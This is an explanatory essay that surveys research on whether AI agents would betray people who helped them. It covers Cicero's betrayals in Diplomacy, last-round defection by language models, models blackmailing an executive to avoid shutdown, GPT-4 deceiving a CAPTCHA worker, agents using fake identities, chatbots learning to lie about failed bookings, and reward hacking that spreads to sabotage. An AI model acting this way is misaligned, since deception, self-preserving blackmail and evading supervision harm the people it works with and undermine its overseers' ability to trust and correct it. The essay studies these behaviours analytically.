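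Yudkowsky and Soares still expect a superintelligence to kill everyone. This is consistent with the argument for keeping promises, which applies only when the other party can tell who will keep them. If an investor can't distinguish an agent that will share the profits from one that is only pretending, being sincere doesn't help the agent get funded. Better tools for reading an AI's motives would help if people used them before handing over the money and refused to fund an agent that failed the test.

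This kind of promise-keeping also protects only people whose decision to help depended on what they expected the AI to do. It could protect the technician if she agreed to train the robots because she believed the agent would pay her pension, but it wouldn't protect the lawyer if she signed the agent's documents without wondering whether it might blame her for a falsified test.

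## How AI systems have treated allies in games and people in tests

Nobody has yet tested whether an AI with lasting power over people it once depended on would keep its promises to them. Researchers have instead seen AI systems make and break promises in games, deal with invented colleagues in tests and occasionally deal with real people. Good conduct in these studies proves little, because an agent that cooperates only while it has to would also behave well under observation. Bad conduct is easier to learn from, provided that the setting didn't invite it.

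### Cicero and its allies

The board game Diplomacy gives players a reason to use allies and then discard them. Seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War, and whoever controls a majority of the map's supply centres wins. Every turn starts with private talks, where players can offer to support each other's armies or agree not to attack. Then everyone moves at once, and the rules don't require anyone to keep an agreement. Players need allies to get ahead, but only one player can win outright, so alliances tend to break down.

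Meta built an AI called Cicero to play Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played anonymously against people in 40 online games. It sent 5,277 messages, scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero had a planner, which predicted the other players' moves and chose its own, and a language model, which turned the plan into messages. Its developers tried to make the messages honest. They labelled human messages with the moves the writers seemed to intend, using a model that had learned from cases where players were probably telling the truth. During a game, Cicero wrote each message to fit the moves it currently planned for that turn. Such messages could warn a player whom Cicero planned to attack, so filters removed messages that would hurt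 Cicero's position.

These methods governed what Cicero wrote, but the planner could still change the plan. It recalculated the moves whenever Cicero sent or received a message, and Cicero played the latest version at the end of the turn. Suppose Cicero plans to stay out of the North Sea and tells England so. If Germany then proposes a joint attack there and the planner scores the attack higher, Cicero attacks, breaking a promise that matched its plan at the time. Training penalised the planner for straying too far from how people play, but that didn't rule out betrayal, because people betray each other in Diplomacy too.

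One of Cicero's developers said publicly that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the game transcripts and found that it had. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero made the plan before the promise, so it hadn't just changed its mind. In another case, it agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon proposed to Germany an attack on England. In a third, playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. It also told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, when a server failure had taken it offline for ten minutes.

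Park and colleagues conclude that Cicero, an AI that plays the game Diplomacy, systematically betrayed its allies when an alliance no longer helped it win. If so, it did in a game what people fear a capable AI would do to those who help it. But Park and colleagues chose striking examples and did not count how often Cicero stayed loyal to an ally. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* had earlier called Cicero "almost entirely honest".

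In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games and counted broken commitments. In each game, two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that an AI was among the players. Cicero won 20 of the games. A program extracted promised moves from the messages and compared them with what each player did. It flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of people's messages to each other.

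The players had the opposite impression. They suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were also less honest with Cicero. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 45 of their messages to other people, although they wrote to Cicero only a little over twice as often. Wongkamjan and colleagues think the players believed that Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge. If that is right, the humans were the clearest example in these games of players whose cooperation depended on how they expected the other player to respond.

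About half of the commitments the program flagged as broken were not, and it missed about three in ten of the real cases. It also looked only for specific moves and checked only the previous message, so it couldn't recognise when a player betrayed a general alliance. The two studies are therefore compatible. Cicero's developers had trained it to write messages that matched its plans for the turn, and it seldom broke a specific promise. It could still drop an ally over several turns, as many of the examples in *AI Deception* show.

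### Whether betrayal in a game counts

Diplomacy players know that someone may betray them, and skilled players admire a well-timed betrayal. A person can break an alliance in the game and still honour every contract at work. Cicero only played Diplomacy, so nobody could check whether it was more trustworthy in other settings.

Diplomacy also sets allies against each other more than most partnerships do. If one player wins, the others all lose, so even the best allies' goals must eventually conflict. The enzyme agent and its technician, by contrast, can both benefit. Cicero's betrayals are therefore a poor guide to how an AI would treat an employee.

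Cicero's deception, which its developers hadn't intended, shows how honesty training can fall short. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that the deception came from pursuing a goal through conversation in a game where revealing hostile plans puts players at a disadvantage. Candour can also be a disadvantage in a business negotiation, so an agent trained to write honest messages might still mislead people there.

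*Fig* (2026), which describes an automated tool for drawing out particular behaviours from groups of AI agents, defines betrayal strictly. An agent betrays others only if it abandons or violates an established arrangement, commitment or expectation and gains a strategic advantage by doing so. Ordinary competitive play doesn't count, and neither does stating an intention to betray. This definition is sensible, but it covers an agent that cheats a valuable partner as well as one that drops a useless one, so a high rate of betrayal would not show that a partner's usefulness affected the agent's decision.

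### Language models at the same board

Cicero learned from nearly 13 million messages between human players, but by 2025, general-purpose language models could play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model they tested play France against six copies of a small model. For four of the models, they also tracked France's promises over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another judged whether France's next moves kept them. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the lowest average rate of broken promises, 35.2%, and Kimi-K2 had the highest, 51.2%.

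These rates look far worse than Cicero's 0.76%, but they measure something different. Wongkamjan and colleagues divided the broken commitments by all messages, many of which promised nothing, while Duffy and colleagues divided them by promises. The type of promise also made a large difference:

| Model | Promises not to attack that it broke | Promises of support that it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% | 65.8% |
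| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 71.8% |

A model can easily break a promise of support by accident. In the main tests, the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and support orders were especially prone to errors. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that tried to help but wrote the order incorrectly could appear to have betrayed its ally. Promises not to attack are a better measure, because a model can keep them by leaving its units where they are. Kimi-K2 still broke about half of its promises not to attack.

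The judging adds some uncertainty. In a check on 50 messages, three judges agreed 84% of the time, but all three were GPT-4o at different settings, so they might make the same mistakes.

Some results resemble the concern that an AI will turn on its allies as it gains power and needs them less. For every model except Claude Opus 4, the more supply centres it held, the more hostile it considered its relations with the other players. The models may have judged the situation correctly, because players in Diplomacy have good reason to unite against the leader. The models also broke more promises to their neighbours than to other players. Neighbours were natural allies early on and rivals later, but they are also the easiest players to attack.

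OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players even after it had built a large army, and Duffy and colleagues suspected that it was reluctant to take territory from allies. When they tested this by banning conversation, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.65 when the players could talk. This could be because o3 treated its agreements as binding, or because it was worse than Kimi-K2 at profiting from negotiation.

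*Agent Island* (2026) describes another kind of game, in which players vote to eliminate each other. Before voting, one model listed its agreements and ruled out voting against an ally it had made a pact with in the first round. It favoured voting out a player at the centre of a group targeting this ally. It called the pact the most consistently honoured commitment in the game. But the ally was still useful to it, so a model that gave promises no weight might have voted the same way.

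AI systems broke promises to allies in the games studied by Wongkamjan and colleagues and by Duffy and colleagues. Neither group measured how useful an ally still was when a player broke a promise, so the results don't show that the AI systems did so because their allies had stopped being useful.

### The last round

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a clearer test, because a partner's future cooperation is worth nothing in the last round. In Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 25 language models played versions of the game that they knew would last ten rounds. As in the repeated game described earlier, players earned 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 5 for betraying a cooperator.

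Suppose the partner plays tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. A model that always cooperates scores 30 points in ten rounds. One that betrays the partner only in the last round scores 32. If it starts betraying a round earlier, the partner retaliates in round ten and the total falls back to 30. A model that defects from the start scores 14. The best selfish plan against this partner is therefore to cooperate for nine rounds and betray it in the tenth.

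Gemini 3 Pro's results look much like that plan, though it cooperated less than perfectly in the early rounds:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 2.7% | below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro was still cooperating more than 54% of the time in round nine. In round ten, the Gemini 3 models' written reasoning also changed, from often mentioning trust and reputation to using words such as "strategic" and "defect". People also cooperate less near a known end, typically between 10% and 20% of the time in the final round, so Gemini 3 Pro cooperated less in that round than most people do, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more.

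Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may instead be disinclined to reason backward from the last round when deciding whether to cooperate. It is also hard to tell how much of the remaining defection was exploitation, because the models' opponents included programs that always defect, and a model has little reason to cooperate with those.

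So at least some models betray a partner more when the partner stops being useful. But in this game a partner can punish a betrayal only by withholding future cooperation. Its usefulness (b in the rule about the technician) and its power to punish (pL) therefore disappear together. Gemini 3 Pro may have defected because its partner had nothing more to offer or because its partner could no longer retaliate, and we can't tell which from this result.

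Cooperation may not collapse late in the game when models don't know which round is the last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every game lasted 15 rounds, but the models didn't know this, and they cooperated between 89% and 95% of the time through to the end. This fits the idea that knowing when the game will end triggers the betrayal, though the comparison is rough because the two studies differ in other ways.

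Some models may stay loyal only because they don't notice when betrayal would benefit them. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the end of the game was uncertain than when it was fixed. Smaller models acted the same either way, and none of the models became more likely to defect in a round they knew was the last. The larger model seems to have learned to associate uncertain endings with cooperation, rather than reasoning backward from the final round. If more capable models are better at that reasoning, a small model's good behaviour in the final round is weak evidence of how its successors will behave.

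In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) set the chance that the game would stop after each round at 10%, 25% or 75%. They used the same payoffs as Affonso, so by the threshold worked out earlier, betraying a partner who never forgives should be the better strategy only in the 75% setting. They entered small models from OpenAI and Google in tournaments with simple programs, added an Anthropic model in one tournament, and collected almost 32,000 decisions with written reasons.

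In games run by Payne and Alloui-Cros, Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them, and Claude 3 Haiku was the most willing to restore cooperation after a betrayal, including its own. Gemini once cited the 25% chance that the game would end to justify seeking short-term points, although its opponent had also already defected twice. The researchers told every model to maximise its total score, so a model that betrayed its partner was following instructions. They also ran each main setting only once.

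These reputations didn't last. Among the models Affonso tested, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the fall didn't affect all of OpenAI's newer models equally. Anyone who trusts an agent because its predecessor behaved well should probably run new tests after each upgrade.

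### A treacherous turn in miniature

Stuart Armstrong designed a toy version of the treacherous turn in 2016, using characters from a Zelda video game. In Michaël Trazzi's later implementation, an agent collects hearts by trading gems with a shopkeeper. The agent could get more hearts by taking over the shopkeeper's heart machine, but it is heavily penalized if it tries this while he is alive. At first, its arrows kill him only half the time, and the agent loses the equivalent of ten hearts if it misses. After 100 steps it gets a bow that never misses. The agent learned to deliver gems for the first 100 steps and then kill the shopkeeper.

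The agent was less cunning than that sounds. In *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025) point out that it had memorised a sequence of moves on a board of 24 squares and failed badly if it started on a different square. They then trained neural-network agents, which usually cope better with variety, on boards with random layouts. Once these agents learned to deliver gems, they stopped exploring and never discovered that killing the shopkeeper earned a higher reward.

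Ashcraft and colleagues got agents to betray a shopkeeper only by training them to do it. They rewarded the agents for delivering gems in some games and for killing the shopkeeper in others, where the agents started with a better bow. When the bow instead appeared partway through a game, agents trained this way or by imitating a scripted traitor switched sides correctly in 75% to 89% of trials.

In a second, less contrived game, a supervisor punishes an agent for taking a short cut but is absent half the time. The agents learned to take the short cut whenever he was absent and never when he was there. Ashcraft and colleagues don't count this as a true treacherous turn, because the training covered both situations. But the result does show that an agent can learn that a penalty applies only under supervision.

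The neural-network agents did not betray the shopkeeper on their own. This is mildly reassuring about systems that learn purely by trial and error, because they may never try a betrayal that would have benefited them. It is less reassuring about language models, which were trained on many stories about betrayal and don't need to discover the idea by chance.

### Invented colleagues

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a more realistic test, in which Anthropic put 16 language models from several developers in charge of an invented company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model has a goal and learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

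In a harsher scenario, the executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring rescuers. Most of the models were willing to cancel it.

The researchers acknowledged that these scenarios are contrived. They left the models few choices besides failing at their goal or harming someone, and they placed the affair and the shutdown so close together in the emails that blackmail was an obvious option. A real office has thousands of routine messages and usually someone to complain to. The rates therefore don't show how often a deployed model would blackmail anyone.

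The models may not have been just playing along with a story. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. But the researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written and did not assign its belief at random, so something else about the runs may explain part of the gap.

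The blackmail scenario has been public since 2025, which makes newer models harder to judge. A model that never blackmails the executive may have better values than earlier models, or its training data may have included descriptions of the scenario. Researchers would learn more from unfamiliar scenarios with the same structure.

The executive's position also differs from the technician's. The model harmed the executive because he stood in its way, while he could still switch it off. The test shows that some models would seriously harm a person to protect a goal, at least in fiction, so whatever care they had for him wasn't enough to stop them. It doesn't show how they would treat someone who had helped them and whom they no longer needed.

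### Real people

The best-known case with a real person is from 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4, in a test before its release, needed someone to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. As Park and colleagues recount, it got a worker to do this by pretending to be a person with a vision disability. The harm was small, and a single episode can't show how often this would happen. But the worker didn't know he was helping an AI, and the truth would probably have affected his decision.

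In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported on 122 runs of AI agents. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, spread over 10 of the runs (about 8%). In one case, an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer who hadn't taken any job from an AI.

A maintainer decides which changes go into a program that other people may rely on. If several strangers press for something, the maintainer may take that as evidence that real users want it. If the strangers are invented, that evidence is misleading, and the maintainer may waste time on them or do what they ask.

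This result is more worrying than a blackmail rate from an invented office because the agent didn't have to be told a story about a dying executive to produce it. But 10 runs out of 122 is a small number, and the proportion would depend on the models and tasks. The agent also mistreated the maintainer even though he, or at least his agreement, was useful to it.

### What agents write about humans

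AI agents also talk about people among themselves. In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts and comments. Their archive holds about 1.08 million posts and 1.11 million comments by 103,408 agents. They searched for sentences that seemed to generalise about humans, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 decide which ones did and label their content.

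The search produced 17,343 candidate sentences from 14,729 posts, which is about 1.4% of the total. GPT-5.1 classed 5,248 of the sentences as judgments about human competence, friendliness, morality or autonomy. Of these judgments, 68.5% were about competence, and 53.4% were negative judgments about competence. Typical complaints were that humans are slow, fail to notice things and can't check work at the speed of a machine. Other posts complained that humans demand service but give no care or trust in return.

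Xu and colleagues also found a small set of posts that went further, by reading the results of a keyword search for hostility. Some described human supervisors as people to manipulate with staged faults or false status reports. Others called humans outdated and imagined a future that had "optimized out" human beings, which is very close to saying that people should be discarded once they are no longer useful.

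Some of this language may spread. Xu and colleagues found 36 posts with comments that used insulting biological names for people, such as "meatbags". Comments under 11 of these posts repeated the insult or a similar one, and five of the agents that repeated it had not used such words before. The study was observational, so these agents might have picked up the words somewhere else.

None of this is strong evidence of how the agents would act. An agent loses nothing by writing a hostile post, but it may be switched off for cheating a helper. Language models are also trained on a lot of science fiction about machines that despise humans, and they may well imitate it on a social network for AI agents. Some agents may be playing characters that their human owners chose. An agent with a serious plan to betray people would have good reason not to publish it. An agent that complains about slow humans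 might still pay them on time, just as people complain about their bosses online and still do their jobs.

Agents read each other's posts and may later draw on them, so a network full of claims that human oversight is worthless could make some agents more willing to avoid it. To test this, researchers would have to show the posts to some agents and not others, then compare what both groups did when a person tried to supervise them.

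### Using, deceiving and dropping

AI systems use people. Luna hired shop workers because it couldn't stock shelves, and doing so wasn't wrong in itself. AI systems also sometimes deceive the people they use. Cicero deceived other players in a game that rewards deception, but GPT-4 and the agent with the fake identities deceived people who hadn't agreed to take part in such a game.

There is much less evidence that AI systems drop people because they are no longer useful. Cicero abandoned allies when other plans looked better, and Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the one round where its partner had nothing left to give, but the rules of both games allow this. None of the cases with real people shows an AI betraying someone after it stopped needing them. Such cases would be hard to find so far, because today's agents rarely have lasting obligations to anyone.

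A variation on the ten-round game could help show whether a model betrays its partner because the partner is no longer useful or because it can no longer punish the model. Researchers could tell the model that its partner will cooperate in every round no matter what, so the partner can never punish it but stays useful until the end. If the model defects from the first round, it is responding to the lack of punishment. If it cooperates for nine rounds and defects only in the tenth, the partner's loss of usefulness is a better explanation. Affonso has already had models play against a program that always cooperates and has made his data public, but his models weren't told the program's strategy and had to work it out.

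## Which features of a system make the behaviour likely

Tests have not yet shown whether an AI would drop someone because they were no longer useful, but they help identify which features of a system would make this more likely. Seven keep coming up: goals about distant outcomes, rewards that depend on people's reactions, detailed knowledge of each person, memory that outlasts a conversation, the ability to replace a helper, little penalty for getting caught, and the lack of any care for people or firm rule that would stop the AI. Customers want several of these, so developers can't simply remove them all.

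### Goals about distant outcomes

An agent with the goal of building a profitable enzyme business within four years has a reason to recruit the technician, keep her happy, and reconsider whether it needs her once the robots arrive. A program that answers one question and stops has no such reason, because it gains nothing from her work next year. The agent's long-term goal probably makes it treat her better at first. For example, the agent will pay a doubtful expense claim if a quarrel might mean losing the next experiment.

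Gemini 3 Pro's betrayals in the last round of the ten-round game are some evidence for this. Steven Byrnes expects stronger AIs to search for outcomes even more, but nobody has shown that today's agents hold goals that span years.

Developers could give an agent short assignments and let people decide what comes next. This helps while people can still punish the agent, but once they no longer can, Thompson's warning about short-sighted AIs applies.

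### Rewards for people's reactions

If developers reward an AI for pleasing people, it learns to do whatever pleases them. That is usually good work, except when people can't see what the AI did or when they want something that will hurt them.

Mohseni shows how a poor measure weakens care. Let α be the weight an AI gives to a measure of people's welfare, from 0 to 1, and let ψ be how closely that measure follows their actual welfare. The AI then bargains as if its care for people were

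αψ ÷ (1 − α + αψ)

With α = 0.8 and a perfect measure, the result is 0.8. If ψ is 0.25, the result falls to 0.5. This assumes that the inaccurate part of the measure stays fixed. An AI that can talk to people may be able to increase that part, which would be worse.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot to favour the replies these users liked, collected new conversations with the trained version, and repeated the process.

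In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for a user and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of going, for instance by questioning whether to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users said they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rewarded the chatbot for agreeing, so it learned to encourage them. It also learned to leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and to agree with extreme political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

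In reality, not everyone rewards bad advice, so the researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like setting susceptible. The background notes implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others could make their own decisions. The chatbot learned to encourage the susceptible users' harmful plans and to treat almost everyone else properly. It could still identify the susceptible users when the notes didn't imply that they were gullible.

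An auditor could easily miss this. If she read 50 randomly chosen conversations, she would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect it either, since the chatbot scored about the same as before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed safety examples into the training data, where they made up three quarters of the total in some runs. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and steered people away from them more subtly.

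The chatbot's written reasoning was no more reliable as a warning. When the researchers let it reason before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so someone who read only the reasoning might have thought it cared about the user.

Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour, although even those are small by current standards. The main weakness is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, that did involve real people, though with lower stakes. In that study, training on human feedback taught models to mislead evaluators about whether their answers were correct.

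If an enzyme company scores its AI agent on a technician's monthly satisfaction surveys, the agent may learn to keep her happy until the last survey, whether or not it plans to pay her bonus. The owners could instead survey her a year after she leaves and check her answers against her bank statements.

### Knowing and remembering each person

A good assistant knows what the people it works with want and what they can do. A manipulative agent can use the same knowledge to work out which promise will persuade a technician, and whether she can afford to sue when it breaks that promise.

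The therapy experiment is direct evidence that clues about a person can determine how an AI treats her. Williams and colleagues contrast users with the paid workers who rate a model's answers. A model generally knows nothing about the particular worker who will score it, so it can only learn tricks that work on most raters, whereas it can learn different tricks for different kinds of users.

Developers could limit an agent's knowledge of people to what its job requires. They could also send it the same request from customers with different backgrounds and compare the replies. In a similar test, Williams and colleagues gave one user two sets of character traits and saw the chatbot's advice change.

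It is less clear whether lasting memory makes an agent more dangerous. An agent needs memory both to carry out a four-year deception and to pay a bonus it promised four years ago. Luna, the shop manager, lost track of its own attendance policy, and an enzyme agent with a worse memory might cheat the technician by accident.

Some researchers expect manipulation to get worse when developers train AIs over longer periods. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, which is plausible, though their experiment doesn't show it.

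The safest arrangement is probably to let the agent remember its promises and to keep a second copy that it can't edit. The technician should be able to read that copy.

### Replacing a helper and getting away with it

An AI agent that relies on a technician to run experiments loses little by dropping the technician once robots can do the work. People largely stopped keeping working horses once machines could replace them, and this is better evidence for this part of the concern than any AI experiment.

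Even a law that requires a human signature won't protect the lawyer if the agent can hire another lawyer. The owners could keep the power to dismiss people, so that the agent at least couldn't dismiss her on its own, although they might simply approve what it recommends.

An agent that can replace a technician may still treat her well if it expects to lose a lot by cheating her. Some neural-network agents took a short cut only when their supervisor was absent, which shows that an AI can learn to behave differently when it is unsupervised. A ruinous fine deters the agent only if somebody can prove what it did, so the technician would probably get more protection from independent records and a regulator she can contact without going through the agent.

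### How training can remove care and rules

Developers may try to train an agent to care about people and keep its promises, but later training unrelated to the technician could undo their work.

Reinforcement learning often relies on automatic checks that a model can cheat. For example, a programming model might pass a test by tampering with it instead of fixing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. The same year, Taylor and colleagues found that training models on examples of cheating similarly led to other kinds of misbehaviour.

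Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution could fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing in the answers the tests expected. The instructions hinted at these tricks. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end.

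The researchers then put the model in situations unrelated to programming. In one, it assisted a trading firm and learned from emails that the board would expand the AI's role if one more human manager broke the rules, and it could invent a violation and frame somebody. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the firm from installing a system that would detect its misconduct. An automated auditor also tested it in a range of other conversations. Models that had learned to cheat on the programming problems behaved worse overall, while those that hadn't did not get worse.

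The trading test resembles what the enzyme agent might do to its lawyer. But the model framed a manager to gain influence, and the test did not measure whether it treated people worse once it had no use for them. The hints also made cheating easier to discover than it might be in ordinary training.

Two changes to the training reduced the spread. One was to fix the tests so that the model couldn't cheat. The other, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. It still learned to cheat, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. One explanation is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't also learn to break rules.

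Jose and Stastny tested whether they could give a model the same protection in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed convinced, as it described cheating favourably and defended this view in debates. But after the same programming training, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale where higher scores mean more misconduct, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

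The documents did have an effect when Jose and Stastny used them to connect cheating with particular ethical opinions. Models that later learned to cheat also adopted those opinions. Jose and Stastny think such documents can create a new association but don't easily replace an old one, such as the one between cheating and being bad. For the enzyme company, this means an agent could give excellent answers about why promises matter and still respond badly to its next round of training.

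Other findings make it harder to rely on inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues, who also reproduced the 2025 work, found no measurable benefit from the technique in the models they tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide this kind of misbehaviour so that it appears only in certain contexts. Developers can avoid the problem at its source by fixing the tests, but they have to find the flaws before the model does.

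### Selection among systems

Developers copy some versions of an AI and retire others. If the versions they copy care less about people than the ones they retire, care for people could become rare even if no individual system stopped caring.

In Mohseni's model of AIs that police each other, aligned versions leave a share x of their resources for people. If monitors catch a misaligned version with probability q and take a fraction σ of its resources, misaligned versions spread when

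σq < x

When the monitors come from the same population, this produces the tipping point described earlier. Let q₀ be the detection rate when every monitor is aligned. Misaligned versions take over once their share of the population passes

1 − x ÷ (σq₀)

Suppose aligned versions leave people 25% of their resources, and a fully aligned set of monitors would catch half of the misaligned versions and take everything they have. The tipping point is then 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 50%. If aligned versions left people 40%, the tipping point would fall to 20%, so greater generosity makes a population easier for misaligned versions to invade.

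One very kind AI might not be enough to protect people. If several AIs care about people to some extent, each would rather have another one contribute. In Mohseni's model, an AI contributes only after every AI that cares more has given away all it has, and the AIs that give the most then grow the least.

Mohseni's model assumes that versions of an AI spread faster if they keep more resources. At present, developers and customers largely decide which versions survive, and they can favour helpful ones. The model allows for this by treating it as a penalty when a developer retires a bad version. The concern becomes more serious if AIs start to pay for their own copies.

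*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a way for helpfulness to survive without anyone punishing unhelpful AIs. Copies of an AI share software and data centres, so they can all fail together. Suppose the AI can't restart itself, and people restart only the copies that have helped them. A family of copies that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, when it disappears, while a family in which some copies help grows a little more slowly but survives.

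Let p be the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and use, and c the fraction of a copy's growth that it gives up by helping. Let s be the chance that people judge a copy correctly when they decide whether to restart it, and a the AI's ability to restart itself as a fraction of theirs. Over the long run, selection favours helpful behaviour in this share of copies, with any result outside 0 to 1 rounded to the nearer limit:

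p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a) ÷ (2s − 1)

With p = 0.02, c = 0.1, no self-repair and people who always judge correctly, the share is 20%. It falls to about 15% if people judge correctly 95% of the time, and below about 86% accuracy, selection favours no help at all. Even with perfect judgement, the share reaches zero once the AI is about a fifth as good as people at restarting its copies, so an AI can lose its reason to help well before it could manage without people.

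These results assume that people offer only repairs. If people also reward helpful copies in ordinary times, and the extra reward makes up for what the copies lose by helping, copies that always help do best in the model. This still requires people to have something that lets the AI grow.

In the model, an AI that depends completely on human repairs also can't drive people to extinction, even if it does little for them. As the number of people falls, the AI recovers less well from each failure and shrinks too, which protects the population as a whole but not any particular technician.

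The two models differ on whether heavier penalties always help. They do in Mohseni's model, because monitors never punish an aligned AI by mistake. In Lo and Zhao's example, people judge 10% of copies wrongly, and a copy loses 10% of its growth by helping, 15% by pretending to help and 20% by escaping human control. Helpful copies grow fastest only if the penalty takes between about 12% and 56% of a copy's growth. Selfish copies grow fastest below that range and pretenders above it, because people sometimes punish a helpful copy by mistake but never catch a good pretender. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misconduct visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misconduct and continued it.

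If people stop distinguishing between helpful and selfish copies, even a small disadvantage from helping adds up. When helping reduces a copy's growth by 5% in each cycle, the number of helpful copies relative to selfish ones falls to about 8% of its starting level after 50 cycles. People may well stop, because checking takes effort and those who don't check still benefit when others do.

Nobody knows the values of these quantities, and Lo and Zhao say their thresholds are not forecasts. Lo and Zhao also treat each AI's behaviour as a fixed tendency, but a capable agent might change its behaviour if it noticed that people had stopped checking.

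### Which features must occur together

An AI will discard a person for no longer being useful only if it chooses its actions for their results, can do without the person, expects to lose little by dropping them, and has neither enough care for them nor a firm enough rule to stop it. If any of these conditions is not met, the person is safe from this particular danger, though the AI could still harm them by mistake or because its owners ordered it to.

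An agent with a short-term goal can also behave this way. If it is interested only in this quarter's profit, it can withhold an employee's bonus. A distant goal explains why the agent might treat her well for four years first, and gives it more reason to gather power in the meantime. The remaining features make deception easier or the harm more precise.

| Feature | Part it plays | What would weaken it |
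|---|---|---|
| Distant goals | Pursuing some goal is necessary; a distant one lets the agent wait | Short assignments, with people choosing the next |
| Rewards for reactions | Encourage deception | Scoring results that people can check later |
| Knowledge of each person | Helps the agent choose a victim and a method | Less personal data; identical requests from different users |
| Lasting memory | Supports long deceptions and long promises | A record of promises the agent can't edit |
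| Ability to replace a helper | Necessary | People deciding when to end someone's job |
| Low cost of getting caught | Necessary | Independent records and a usable right to complain |
| No sufficient care or rule | Necessary | Training tasks the AI can't cheat on; new tests after each round |

A chat assistant seems unlikely to use people and then discard them, even if it has a detailed profile of its user, remembers past conversations and was trained to please her. It usually owes her nothing beyond the present conversation, and it needs so little from her that there is no clear point at which she would stop being useful. Its developer can also read the logs and retrain it. The therapy experiment suggests that the greater danger is an assistant that encourages a dependent user to harm herself because that answer pleases her.

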